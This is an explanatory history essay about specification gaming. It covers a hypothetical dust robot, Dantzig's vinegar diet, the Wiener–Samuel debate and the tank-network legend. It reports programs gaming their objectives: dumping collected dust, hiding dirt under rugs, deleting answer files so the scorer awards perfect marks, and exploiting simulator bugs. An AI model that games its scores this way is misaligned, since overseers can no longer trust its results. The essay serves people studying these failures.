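# Early stories of AI programs that took their goals too literally: which happened and what each shows

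## How a program can satisfy its instructions and miss their purpose

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on an objective as written but misses what its authors intended. People have told stories about such programs since the 1950s. A rule in Eurisko, a discovery program of the early 1980s, gave itself credit for other rules' discoveries. An evolved circuit relied on the physics of one particular chip, and a game-playing program paused Tetris to avoid losing. In a story often told alongside these, an army neural network learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. Researchers cite such cases as evidence on whether a machine that follows its instructions can be relied on to do what people meant.

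The stories vary widely in quality as evidence. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) wrote that most of the anecdotes in their field had spread only by word of mouth, which is prone to error and loss. Judging a story takes some knowledge of how a program uses a score and some care about who first wrote the story down.

### Objective, proxy and search

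An objective is the quantity that a program's builders set it to maximize or minimize. A proxy is a measurable quantity used as the objective in place of what people want. Search is any procedure that tries candidate behaviours or designs and keeps the ones that score better.

Suppose a flat has 120 grams of dust on its floor and a cleaning robot picks up 60 grams an hour. The owner wants a clean floor, but dust is easier to measure than cleanliness, so she makes the objective grams of dust collected per hour, averaged over an eight-hour shift. A robot that vacuums the flat and then stops collects 120 grams in two hours, which averages 15 grams an hour over the shift. The robot can score higher if it empties its bag onto the floor and starts again. Emptying takes ten minutes, and collecting the dust again takes only twenty because it lies in a single heap. In the remaining six hours the robot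 can do this twelve times and collect another 1,440 grams, for a total of 1,560 grams, or 195 grams an hour. This is thirteen times the score of the robot that stopped, although the floor is no cleaner at the end of the shift than it was after two hours.

Nothing malfunctioned here, since the scale read correctly and the search kept the behaviour that earned 195 over the one that earned 15. Whether the proxy fails depends partly on which behaviours the search considers. If they are all routes around the room with the bag shut, more dust does mean a cleaner floor, and the proxy works. It fails once they include emptying the bag. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, so a slight error in the specification can matter more as algorithms improve. Economists call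 a closely related problem Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one when somebody makes it a target. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, illustrate it with a robot whose reward depends on how much cleaning fluid it uses, and which might therefore pour bleach down the drain.

The dust example is an old one. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, warned in a footnote that a clever agent scored on the dirt it cleaned up would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. They added that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder than weighing the dirt. A later edition of the chapter suggests giving one point for each clean square at each time step. Under that rule the agent gains nothing by emptying the bag, but someone would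 still need a way to find out which squares are clean.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example of this problem in a simulated room with 25 squares, four of them dirty. The training score counts the squares that a sensor does not register as dirty, so the program can raise it by carrying dirt to a bin or by putting a rug over it. After 500 practice runs, the program scored 23 out of a possible 24, with two patches of dirt under rugs and none in the bin. Osei also wrote two behaviours by hand, one that always hid the dirt and one that always disposed of it. Across 20 room layouts, their average sensor scores were 24.0 and 23.9, so hiding had almost no scoring advantage. It was easier to discover by chance, however, because it takes one action while disposal takes several. In this room, the rise in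 the sensor score exceeds the amount of dirt delivered to the bin by exactly the amount hidden plus any still being carried when time runs out. The study shows how this failure can arise, but it is one preprint with one trained layout and does not show how often programs behave this way.

### How three kinds of program use a score

An evolutionary algorithm searches by copying, varying and selecting candidate designs according to a score, called the fitness function. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before falling; the algorithm breeds from the controllers that went farthest. For the dust robot, an engineer might start with 100 random control programs, run each through a simulated shift and weigh the dust. The algorithm would discard the worst 80, make five copies of each of the other 20 with small random changes, and repeat this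 for hundreds of generations. If one of those changes happens to make a program open the bag over the floor, that program collects more dust and leaves more copies, so the trick can spread without anyone having thought of it.

Reinforcement learning usually works on a single program that changes as it practises. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as repeated trial and error by which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the target is the total reward over time. The agent can therefore learn to empty the bag even though emptying it brings no immediate reward. If it empties the bag by accident and then collects 120 grams of easy dust, the learning procedure assigns part of the later reward to the emptying and makes it more likely next time. When rewards come too rarely for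 a program to learn from, designers often use reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards, such as a small one for each move towards the nearest dirt, so that the program finds the goal faster. These extra rewards become part of the objective, and, as Krakovna and colleagues note, badly designed ones can change which behaviour scores best.

A trained classifier sorts inputs into categories. Its builders collect examples labeled with the right answers, such as photographs of floors marked "clean" or "dirty". The training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers to make its score, the number of errors on those examples, as small as possible. The builders test the trained program on photographs they kept out of the training. An ordinary classifier cannot move dust or empty a bag, so the score only determines which rule the program ends up with, and two rules that give the same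 answers on the examples get the same score.

### Four faults that the stories merge

The dust robot's objective omits something people want. Its score accurately measures the grams collected but doesn't account for where the dust came from. Lehman and colleagues report a real case from optics, in which an evolutionary algorithm designed a lens system that outperformed two earlier families of solutions by a factor of two. The design met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Specialists know many things they never think to write into a fitness function, and a limit on thickness was evidently one of them.

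Scorer tampering means raising the score by interfering with the mechanism that computes it or the records it uses. A robot that leaned on the scale would be tampering, and its score would no longer even measure grams correctly. Amodei and colleagues point out that every reward, even one as abstract as a board game score, has to be computed by something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, which a program with enough access could alter. In an anecdote from Lehman and colleagues, an algorithm evolved repairs for faulty software, and the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and all the other candidates perfect scores.

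In an environment exploit, success depends on an unplanned property of the simulator, the hardware or the surroundings. Suppose the owner now scores a simulated robot on how clean the floor is, which is what she wants. If a bug in the simulator lets dust pass through walls, a robot that pushes dust into the wall earns full marks. The objective is sound and nobody has tampered with the scoring, but in a real flat the same robot would leave a line of dust along the skirting board. During the development of the video game NERO, evolving robots learned to climb vertical walls by wiggling, which worked because of a little-known bug in the game engine. The unplanned property can also be physical, as with the circuit that depended on its chip.

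Omissions, tampering and environment exploits are all forms of specification gaming, and some cases fall between them. Lehman and colleagues describe how the computer scientist William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists' energy model supplied the fitness function, and the algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed this. Because the model served as both simulator and score, the case can equally be called an omission or an environment exploit. Osei's rugs are also a borderline case, but they are best classed as an omission because the sensor still works and correctly reports what is in front of it. A robot that put the rug over the sensor would be tampering.

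A different fault is a wrong cue, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has nothing to do with the task. If someone photographed all the dirty floors in the evening and all the clean ones in the morning, a classifier could label the photos by the lamplight without error. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions instead of their appearance. The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from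 new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate for its predictions.

The goal was sound in these cases. Everyone wanted correct labels, and a network that used shape would have scored as well as the one that used position. The examples failed to exclude the wrong rule, and, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, a network cannot infer from such data which rule its makers intended. With the dust robot, the goal itself was bad, because cheating scored higher than honest cleaning. The two faults are therefore detected differently. The classifier's score will fall on photographs taken in a new house at all hours, but the dust robot will keep scoring well in any house, and only checking the floor will reveal the problem. Fixing the classifier requires better examples, while fixing the robot requires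 a better objective. The tank story, whether or not it is true, is about a wrong cue. It is so familiar that Geirhos and colleagues list "the tank legend" among the names under which researchers have studied the phenomenon.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded only for collecting a coin but learned to go to the end of the level instead, because the two nearly always went together during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses its title term for programs that competently pursue an unwanted goal, and distinguishes this from specification gaming because the specification was correct.

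Researchers disagree on how to classify tampering. Krakovna and colleagues count it as specification gaming. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) groups it with rewriting software tests and camera-angle tricks, as exploits at the "environment level". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says one can see it as a kind of goal misgeneralization. A label such as "reward hacking" is therefore a poor guide to what happened in a given story, and it is safer to ask what the score measured and how the program came to score well.

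### Four grades of documentation

A contemporary report is a technical account published near the time by the people who did the work. It can establish what the program was, what objective it had and what it did, often in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Its explanation of the behaviour may still be wrong. The lack of such a report is only weak evidence against a story. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers have tended to treat these surprises as obstacles, so they fixed the bug and mostly did not publish the episode.

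Many stories therefore rest on the recollection of someone who was there, published years later. Such an account can establish that an episode of this general kind took place and who saw it, but it is weaker evidence for dates, figures and the order of events. It is probably weakest on what people expected beforehand, because hindsight bias leads people to overestimate afterwards how predictable something was. Collections can help by giving each story's source. Dharna and colleagues state that 16 of their 26 anecdotes are newly documented accounts from the scientists themselves, and they list a source for every one.

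The writer of a second-hand report did not witness the events but names a source, so the report is mainly useful for giving readers someone to ask. For example, Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by the colour of its walls but were in fact smelling the paint. A footnote explains that one of them heard this from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s and confirmed it with him by email in 2019. The email makes it nearly certain that Rawlins told the story. It is much weaker evidence for the experiment itself, for which the footnote cites no publication.

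An untraced story is one for which nobody has found a witness or an original document. It can show that people were telling it by a certain date and what moral they drew from it, but not that the event happened. Fifty retellings are no better evidence than one if they all descend from the same telling. The lack of a source doesn't prove that someone made the story up, though, and a real event may lie behind it.

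These grades apply to single claims more than to whole stories, because a story may be true in outline and false in its details. In the 1995 edition of the textbook, the cleaning robot brought in fresh dirt every morning, while in the later edition it dumps the dirt it has just collected. That change is harmless because the robot never existed. When accounts of a real experiment change in the same way, a contemporary report may still prove that the program did something odd, even though the number or motive that everyone repeats has no source.

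## A computed diet of vinegar, and Norbert Wiener's warning, 1945 to 1960

In *The Cost of Subsistence* (1945), the economist George Stigler asked how little a person could spend on food and still get enough nourishment. Researchers had recommended many "low-cost" diets to consumers, but as far as he knew, nobody had worked out the minimum cost of the nutrients those researchers considered adequate.

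His question is now a standard example of a linear program, a problem in which one weighted sum has to be as small or as large as possible while other weighted sums stay within limits. Stigler had 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements, among them 3,000 calories and 70 grams of protein a day. If xⱼ is the quantity of food j and cⱼ is its price per unit, the task is to minimize the cost

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₇₇x₇₇

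while satisfying, for each nutrient i,

aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ₇₇x₇₇ ≥ bᵢ.

Here aᵢⱼ is the amount of nutrient i in one unit of food j, bᵢ is the amount a person needs, and no quantity can be negative.

Stigler knew of no method for solving this exactly, so he used a rule of thumb and arrived at a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, which cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. Two years later, while working on planning methods for the US Air Force, George Dantzig devised the simplex method, which finds the exact optimum of a linear program. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls that Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards tested the method on Stigler's data that autumn. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to reach the true minimum of $39.69, 24 cents below Stigler's figure. The exact answer dropped the evaporated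 milk and added beef liver.

Both diets are cheap and dreary because nothing in the problem refers to taste or variety. Stigler's diet includes 285 pounds of beans a year, and the last pound counts exactly as much as the first in the calculation. The menu can also be short, because when a problem of this kind has nine requirements and a solution exists, there is always a cheapest diet with no more than nine foods.

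Stigler's calculation did not go wrong. He wanted the minimum to show what conventional "low-cost" diets really meant, and, according to Dantzig, he explained his model's weaknesses in detail. He also pointed out in a footnote that officials recommended low-cost diets at twice the price, which infuriated a government home economist. The extra $40 or so a year presumably paid for things he had deliberately left out of his objective. *Stigler's Diet Problem Revisited* (Garille and Gass, 2001) describes how dietitians later built on his formulation to look for diets that were more wholesome but still cheap.

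### Dantzig's own diet

Unlike Stigler, Dantzig planned to follow the diet he computed. In the early 1950s he moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica, and his doctor advised him to lose weight. He decided to use a linear program to choose his meals. He set a limit of 1,500 calories a day and widened the choice to more than 500 foods. He also needed a new objective, since he wasn't trying to save money. He reasoned that dieters are always hungry, so he chose to maximize the feeling of being full. As a proxy for fullness, he used the weight of each food minus the weight of its water. He then told his wife, Anne, to cook whatever meals RAND's IBM 701 computer came up with, starting that evening.

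The first menu was odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig found that his data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water. By rough modern figures, 100 grams of vinegar contain about 95 grams of water and 20 calories, so they should score 5. The same weight of bread contains about 35 grams of water and 250 calories, so it scores 65. Within 1,500 calories, a dieter could have 600 grams of bread, scoring 390, or 7.5 kilograms of vinegar, scoring 375. If the table lists vinegar as having no water, the same 7.5 kilograms score 7,500.

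Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it. The next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit out the brine. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig limited the cubes to three a day, ran the program again, and got a menu with two pounds of bran. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much. He limited bran too, and the next menu had two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead. Anne then took the good ideas from the menus and put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

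The vinegar came from a false entry in the data. It resembles an environment exploit, because the food table stood in for the real world much as a simulator does. The bouillon cubes and the bran came from omissions, since the program would have prescribed them even if every entry in the table had been correct. Nobody had written down a limit on salt, for the reason the doctor gave. Dry weight was also a poor proxy for fullness, because people get full, but the 200th bouillon cube added as much to the score as the first. Dantzig removed or limited one food at a time and left the objective alone, so the program kept prescribing absurd amounts of something else.

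This recollection was published almost forty years after the events, but it comes from the man who built the model, and he explains how the answers arose and what he did about them. There is therefore little reason to doubt that he ran the program and got ridiculous menus. The quantities are less certain, and he cites no printout or RAND report for the episode. Five hundred gallons of vinegar weigh about 1,900 kilograms, which would fit under a ceiling of 1,500 calories only if the table gave vinegar less than one calorie per kilogram. If the table gave it none, the score could have risen without limit. With a realistic calorie figure, the ceiling allows about two gallons. The table may have had a second bad entry, or the number of gallons may have increased as the story was retold. At least one later version has several litres instead.

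Dantzig's claim that his limit on bouillon cubes was the first use of upper bounds in linear programming likewise rests here on his memory alone. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) retells the story from the 1990 article, so it adds no independent evidence.

### Wiener's literal wish-granters

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a general warning about the same difficulty. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce nothing that people have not put into it, which many took to mean that a machine must always remain under its makers' control.

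Wiener argued that a machine may work so fast that people understand what it is doing only after it has finished. An off switch is then little protection, because nobody knows in time that they should use it. He compared the operators to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he has lost the sense of where his limbs are.

The other part of Wiener's warning concerns purpose. He argued that people should expect unsatisfactory results when they work through an agency very different from themselves and give it an incomplete account of what they want. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot effectively interrupt must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

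This demand applies only when people cannot step in, and Dantzig's diet shows why that condition matters. The computer produced four bad menus in a row, but the worst result was a mouthful of brine because Dantzig and his wife looked at each menu before acting on it. If a machine had ordered and served the food by itself, the objective and the data would have had to be right from the start.

Wiener illustrated the danger with folklore. He wrote that the magic in such tales is literal-minded. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy makes a broom carry water and is close to drowning when his master returns. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the son and the company is sending £200 as a consolation. The father wishes his son back, a ghost knocks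 at the door, and he uses his last wish to send it away. Wiener also mentioned the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees him.

These tales make different points. The father gets exactly what he asked for, but by a route he never thought to exclude, which is specification gaming. The apprentice did want water but cannot stop the broom, so his story better fits the argument about control. The genie hardly belongs on the list, because he wants to kill the fisherman and isn't carrying out anyone's instructions.

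The only working programs Wiener described played games. He reported that learning machines played chess at a fair amateur level and, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could clearly beat their programmer at checkers, often with tactics nobody had foreseen. This supported his claim that a machine can surpass and surprise its makers, but it did not show that a machine would pursue the wrong purpose, since the makers of a checkers program want it to win.

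Wiener had only hypothetical examples of machines given the wrong purpose. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by making unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to fight a push-button war by playing war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the games' rules for victory did not match what the country wanted.

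On this central point, Wiener's warning rested on stories and reasoning. The reasoning is sound within its limits, but his examples could not show how often machines pursued the wrong purpose in practice or how much harm they did. The vinegar diet would have been a real, though harmless, case, but Dantzig's article about it did not appear until thirty years later.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its main passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that was not put in, except when it malfunctions. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. The dispute reached the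 newspapers. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows a page from 1960 with the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

Wiener's argument does not depend on these machines having a will, which Samuel rightly said they lacked. Wiener had written in 1952 that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness".

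Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" also fits the vinegar well. The computer derived the vinegar from Dantzig's objective and data by rules he had chosen, and nothing malfunctioned. In that sense everything that came out was something he had put in, but he didn't want the vinegar and didn't know he had asked for it until he read the menu. Samuel's principle explains where a program's behaviour comes from, whereas Wiener was asking whether the programmer can predict it.

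Samuel had already published better evidence on this question than anything in Wiener's article. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, his report of July 1959, describes a program that looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by a weighted sum of features, such as the advantage in pieces. The program could learn to play better than Samuel in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, a little less than Wiener's figure.

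Samuel reported that several early attempts at learning had failed because he had not properly given the program a "sense of direction". His example is an ending with two kings against one, which the stronger side almost always wins. Once the program had stored all these positions as wins, every available move led to another winning position, so the score did not rank the move that would finish the game above the others. Samuel fixed this by reducing the score slightly for each move of look-ahead, so that a quick win counted for more than a slow one. He wanted the program to win, but the earlier score had measured only whether it had a winning position. The failure was small, but Samuel reported it at the time, and his paper appeared before Wiener's lecture.

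Samuel also foresaw two failures and prevented them. The program could seldom search to the end of a game, so he gave it the intermediate goal of gaining pieces, much as later designers would use reward shaping. If he had given the score for pieces the wrong sign, the program would have tried to lose them and become better at it with practice.

The other possible failure is less obvious. Samuel's program adjusted its weights to bring its score for the current position closer to the score it got by looking ahead. He argued that a closer match would mean better play, but admitted in a footnote that this was a logical fallacy. A score that only counted the squares on the board would match perfectly, because their number never changes, but it would be useless for choosing a move. Samuel ruled this out by forcing the program to keep the piece advantage in its score.

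Samuel could find and correct such faults. His program usually took about 30 seconds per move, and he could inspect its games and change its settings by hand. Wiener worried about machines that would act before anyone could do this, but he had no working example of one.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He judged these fears largely unjustified because computers had contributed so much to human progress. That was a fair reply to anyone who expected computers to do more harm than good, but it did not address what would happen if people gave a badly chosen purpose to a machine they could not stop in time.

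## The tank-detecting neural network: a 1960s project and the legend that followed

Samuel could look at his checkers program's mistakes one position at a time. Around 1960, other researchers were building programs to recognize objects in photographs, and it is much harder to see what such a program has learned. The best-known story about a misdirected machine is about one of these programs, a neural network meant to detect tanks.

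In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network (a program that computes its answer through layers of weighted sums, with weights learned from examples) that can find camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each group, and it then classifies the other half without a mistake. The Pentagon tries the network on its own photographs and finds that it does no better than chance. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognize the weather.

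This would be a wrong cue, and testing can miss it. A network that labels every dark picture as a tank will classify all 100 reserved photographs correctly, because they were taken on the same days as the training photographs. On photographs taken in mixed weather, the same rule is right about half the time. All of this is plausible, but nobody has found a person who saw it happen.

### How the versions disagree

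Gwern Branwen, who publishes his research online, collected about twenty versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The account above follows the 2008 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI. Other versions come from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, both critics of AI research; the language researcher Fernando Pereira; the programmer Neil Fraser; a computing course at Rice University; Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI; and Gordon Rugg and Blay Whitby, who wrote introductory textbooks.

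| Teller | Setting | Difference between the two groups of photographs | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | The army, in the early days of neural networks | Tanks in sun, empty woods under cloud | The researchers took more pictures in the same woods |
| Pereira, 1994 | A US defense contractor, no date | Average brightness | The client supplied new pictures |
| Fraser, 1998 | The Pentagon in the 1980s, with 200 photographs | Tanks under cloud, empty woods in sun | The Pentagon ordered a new set |
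| Rice University, 2002 | The US military in the Gulf War | Flattering pictures of friendly tanks, fuzzy spy photographs of enemy ones | Robot tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO researchers | NATO tanks in Arizona sunshine, Warsaw Pact tanks on grey winter steppes | A demonstration for the military failed |
| Minsky, 2011 | An American research institution | Two rolls of film developed differently | The researchers noticed within hours |
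| Whitby, 2012 | An unnamed research team | Tanks in the morning, empty range in the afternoon | The network answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |

Versions of the story differ even on what the network had to distinguish. In 2006 the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote that it was real tanks from plywood ones. A programming tutorial from 2000 has Soviet tanks in the sun and American tanks under cloud, while the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio told the *New York Times* the reverse in 2017. Chris Brew recalled hearing a version in 1984 that had pigeons instead of a network.

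Most of these details must be wrong, because they contradict one another. Something may still have happened, since people garble true stories too. But the differences suggest who copied whom. In every pre-1998 version Branwen found that mentions the weather, the tanks are in the sun. Fraser (1998), in *Neural Network Follies*, put them under cloud, and most later writers who contrast tanks with empty landscape do the same. A 2003 textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur also has Fraser's 200 photographs, his suspicious Pentagon and his joke about the proud owner of an expensive machine for telling whether the sun is out. Fraser had warned that the story "might be apocryphal", but Null and Lobur wrote that the US military had carried out exactly this project. The textbook version probably derives from Fraser's web page, which would mean the two aren't independent sources.

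### From Yudkowsky back to Fredkin

Yudkowsky said that he had seen several versions and had never tracked down an original. Fraser named no source. Pereira described the defense contractor's network in September 1994 in the RISKS Digest, an online forum about the hazards of computing, and asked whether the story was true. Also in 1994, a chemistry tutorial by Royston Goodacre and colleagues credited the story to the BBC television programme *Horizon*. A similar story had appeared in a different BBC series, *The Machine That Changed the World*, on 8 November 1991, so the chemists may have misremembered the title.

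The earliest full printed version anyone has found is in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, a 1992 article by the Dreyfus brothers. They introduced the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus used nearly the same passage in his 1992 book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a revision of his 1972 book, which does not contain the story. In *Detecting Tanks*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2015) noticed that the 1992 book leaves out the words "the legend of" and so presents the story as fact. Writers who give a source for the story tend to cite Dreyfus, but neither the article nor the book cites one, so the trail of citations ends there.

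Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist whose company worked on image processing in the early 1960s, is the only person known to have claimed the story as his own. In February 2013 he wrote to Yudkowsky that about half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a "random net" could learn to detect tanks in a picture of a field. By his account, he stood up after the talk and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had merely learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

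This is a first-hand recollection of a remark at a conference. Fredkin claimed to have seen that the pictures differed, but he only guessed that the net had used the difference. He did not say that anyone had checked this guess, and he mentioned no Pentagon test. If the speaker really had only the two pictures, the guess hardly needed checking, because a net that can tell two pictures apart might be using any difference between them.

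Memories this old are unreliable, and by 2013 Fredkin could have read the story in many places. His account is slightly more credible because it has the tanks in the sun, as the oldest printed versions do, whereas most versions online at the time had them under cloud.

### The Philco project

A real project resembles the legend. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked at Philco, an electronics company in Blue Bell, Pennsylvania. Their paper *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964) described a method for detecting complex targets, including tanks, in aerial photographs. They explained their reasoning more fully in a 1968 paper with their colleague T. J. Harley, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

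The Army wanted a machine to pick out the few reconnaissance photographs that a human interpreter needed to see. In the 1968 paper's worked example, each photograph covers a square of ground 1,000 feet on a side and contains a million points, one per square foot. The machine scans the photograph through a window of 12 by 25 points, about the size of a tank, and classifies each position of the window as containing a target or not.

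The team had very few pictures of enemy equipment. A single weighted sum over the whole window would need 300 weights, one for each point, and a formula that also took account of pairs of points would need close to 45,000. Nobody can estimate that many numbers reliably from a handful of tanks. The team therefore divided the window into 27 overlapping blocks of 5 by 6 points. For each block, the machine computes

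w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀,

where the x's are the values of the block's 30 points and the w's are weights. If the sum passes a threshold, the block counts as a piece of a tank. A second layer then takes a weighted sum of the 27 block decisions and compares it with another threshold to reach the final answer. The team reckoned that designing all this was roughly as demanding as estimating one formula with 57 inputs.

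The system had the structure of a neural network, but the team calculated its weights from the sample pictures by statistical methods rather than having it learn by trial and error. Harley, Kanal and Randall argued that with a fixed set of samples, a "learning machine" could at best match the result of a direct calculation.

They also wanted strict testing. A photograph with a million points, 60 possible orientations and 100 kinds of target gives a machine six billion chances to raise a false alarm, so one that was right 99.9 percent of the time would raise about six million. They warned that a program performs better on the samples used to design it than on new ones, and showed this gap in one of their own experiments. To confirm that a machine met their standard, they wanted it to scan about 300 photographs without a false alarm, and they concluded that only a nearly full-speed prototype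 could do this.

Kanal recalled the outcome in a 1991 book foreword, which Branwen quotes. He dated the design to 1962 and 1963. He wrote that it worked well enough that the Army agency sponsoring it classified the final reports, so the team could not publish them. The money promised for the next stage went to a group working on optical methods. Kanal did not mention any failure.

### Could this machine have learned the weather?

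Branwen doubts it, partly because of how the team prepared its pictures. Harley and colleagues (1962) described a preliminary step called the Laplacian, which removes the "absolute brightness scale" by comparing each point with its neighbours. In its simplest form, it multiplies each point's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of the points above, below, left and right of it.

Consider a patch of three by three points in which the middle one has brightness 30 and the other eight have brightness 10. The Laplacian at the middle is

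4 × 30 − (10 + 10 + 10 + 10) = 80.

If every point becomes 50 units brighter, the result does not change:

4 × 80 − (60 + 60 + 60 + 60) = 80.

If every point becomes half as bright, the contrast between the middle and its surroundings is halved, and so is the result:

4 × 15 − (5 + 5 + 5 + 5) = 40.

The step therefore removes any brightness added evenly to the whole picture, but not differences in contrast. Kanal and Randall also reduced each point to black or white. If the dividing line were at 60, the first two patches would give white and the third black, so a dull day would leave fewer white points, which a program could detect. With the line at zero, halving the contrast would not change which points were white. Branwen found the 1964 description of this step hard to follow, and it is unclear how much of the difference in contrast remained.

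The Laplacian still responds to the edges of shadows. Suppose a shadow covers the right-hand column of the patch, so that its points have brightness 10 while the other six have 30. The Laplacian at the middle is then 4 × 30 − (30 + 30 + 30 + 10) = 20, whereas on evenly lit ground it would be zero. Sunlight produces shadow edges, which are mostly absent under an overcast sky. Fredkin's explanation, that the net distinguished a bright picture from a dim one, fits this program badly. The Dreyfus brothers wrote that the net had learned the difference between woods with and without shadows, which the Laplacian does not rule out.

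The task is better evidence against the legend than the Laplacian is. A machine that moves a small window across a photograph has to tell the tank from the ground beside it, which was photographed under the same sky and on the same film. If it had learned only the weather, it would report tanks all over the photograph or nowhere, and its designers would almost certainly have noticed. The argument is weaker for experiments on separate small pictures, because the pictures of tanks and of empty ground might have been taken on different days. Branwen judged that the photographs in the 1964 paper were taken in similar light, from an aircraft low enough to be under any cloud.

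The program might still have relied on the shape of the shadows that tanks cast in sunlight, and so missed tanks on dull days. Separate test pictures would not have revealed this if they were all taken in sunlight. There is no report that this happened, but the published evidence doesn't rule it out.

### How much of Branwen's explanation is documented

Branwen proposes that Fredkin heard Kanal and Randall speak in the early 1960s and made his remark, which nobody present could confirm or refute. People who liked the remark repeated it until his guess was being told as something that had happened, as occurred in 2023 with a hypothetical story about a military drone. Later tellers added an ending in which somebody discovers the mistake. The team couldn't publish results that might have corrected the rumour because of the Army's secrecy, and Dreyfus then told the story in the form that lasted.

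The project, its design and the Dreyfus texts are documented. Fredkin is the only source for his remark, and Kanal is the only source for the Army's secrecy. No document connects the two men. Kanal and Randall gave a talk on target detection in aerial photographs on 26 August 1964 at WESCON, an electronics convention that alternated between Los Angeles and San Francisco. The date would fit "about half a century ago", but nobody has shown that Fredkin was in the audience.

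His description also fits the Philco machine poorly. "Random net" was a natural name for the early perceptrons, trainable networks whose first layer often had random connections. The Philco team chose the machine's connections deliberately, calculated its weights and argued against training. Fredkin may have used the term loosely, or he may have heard someone else.

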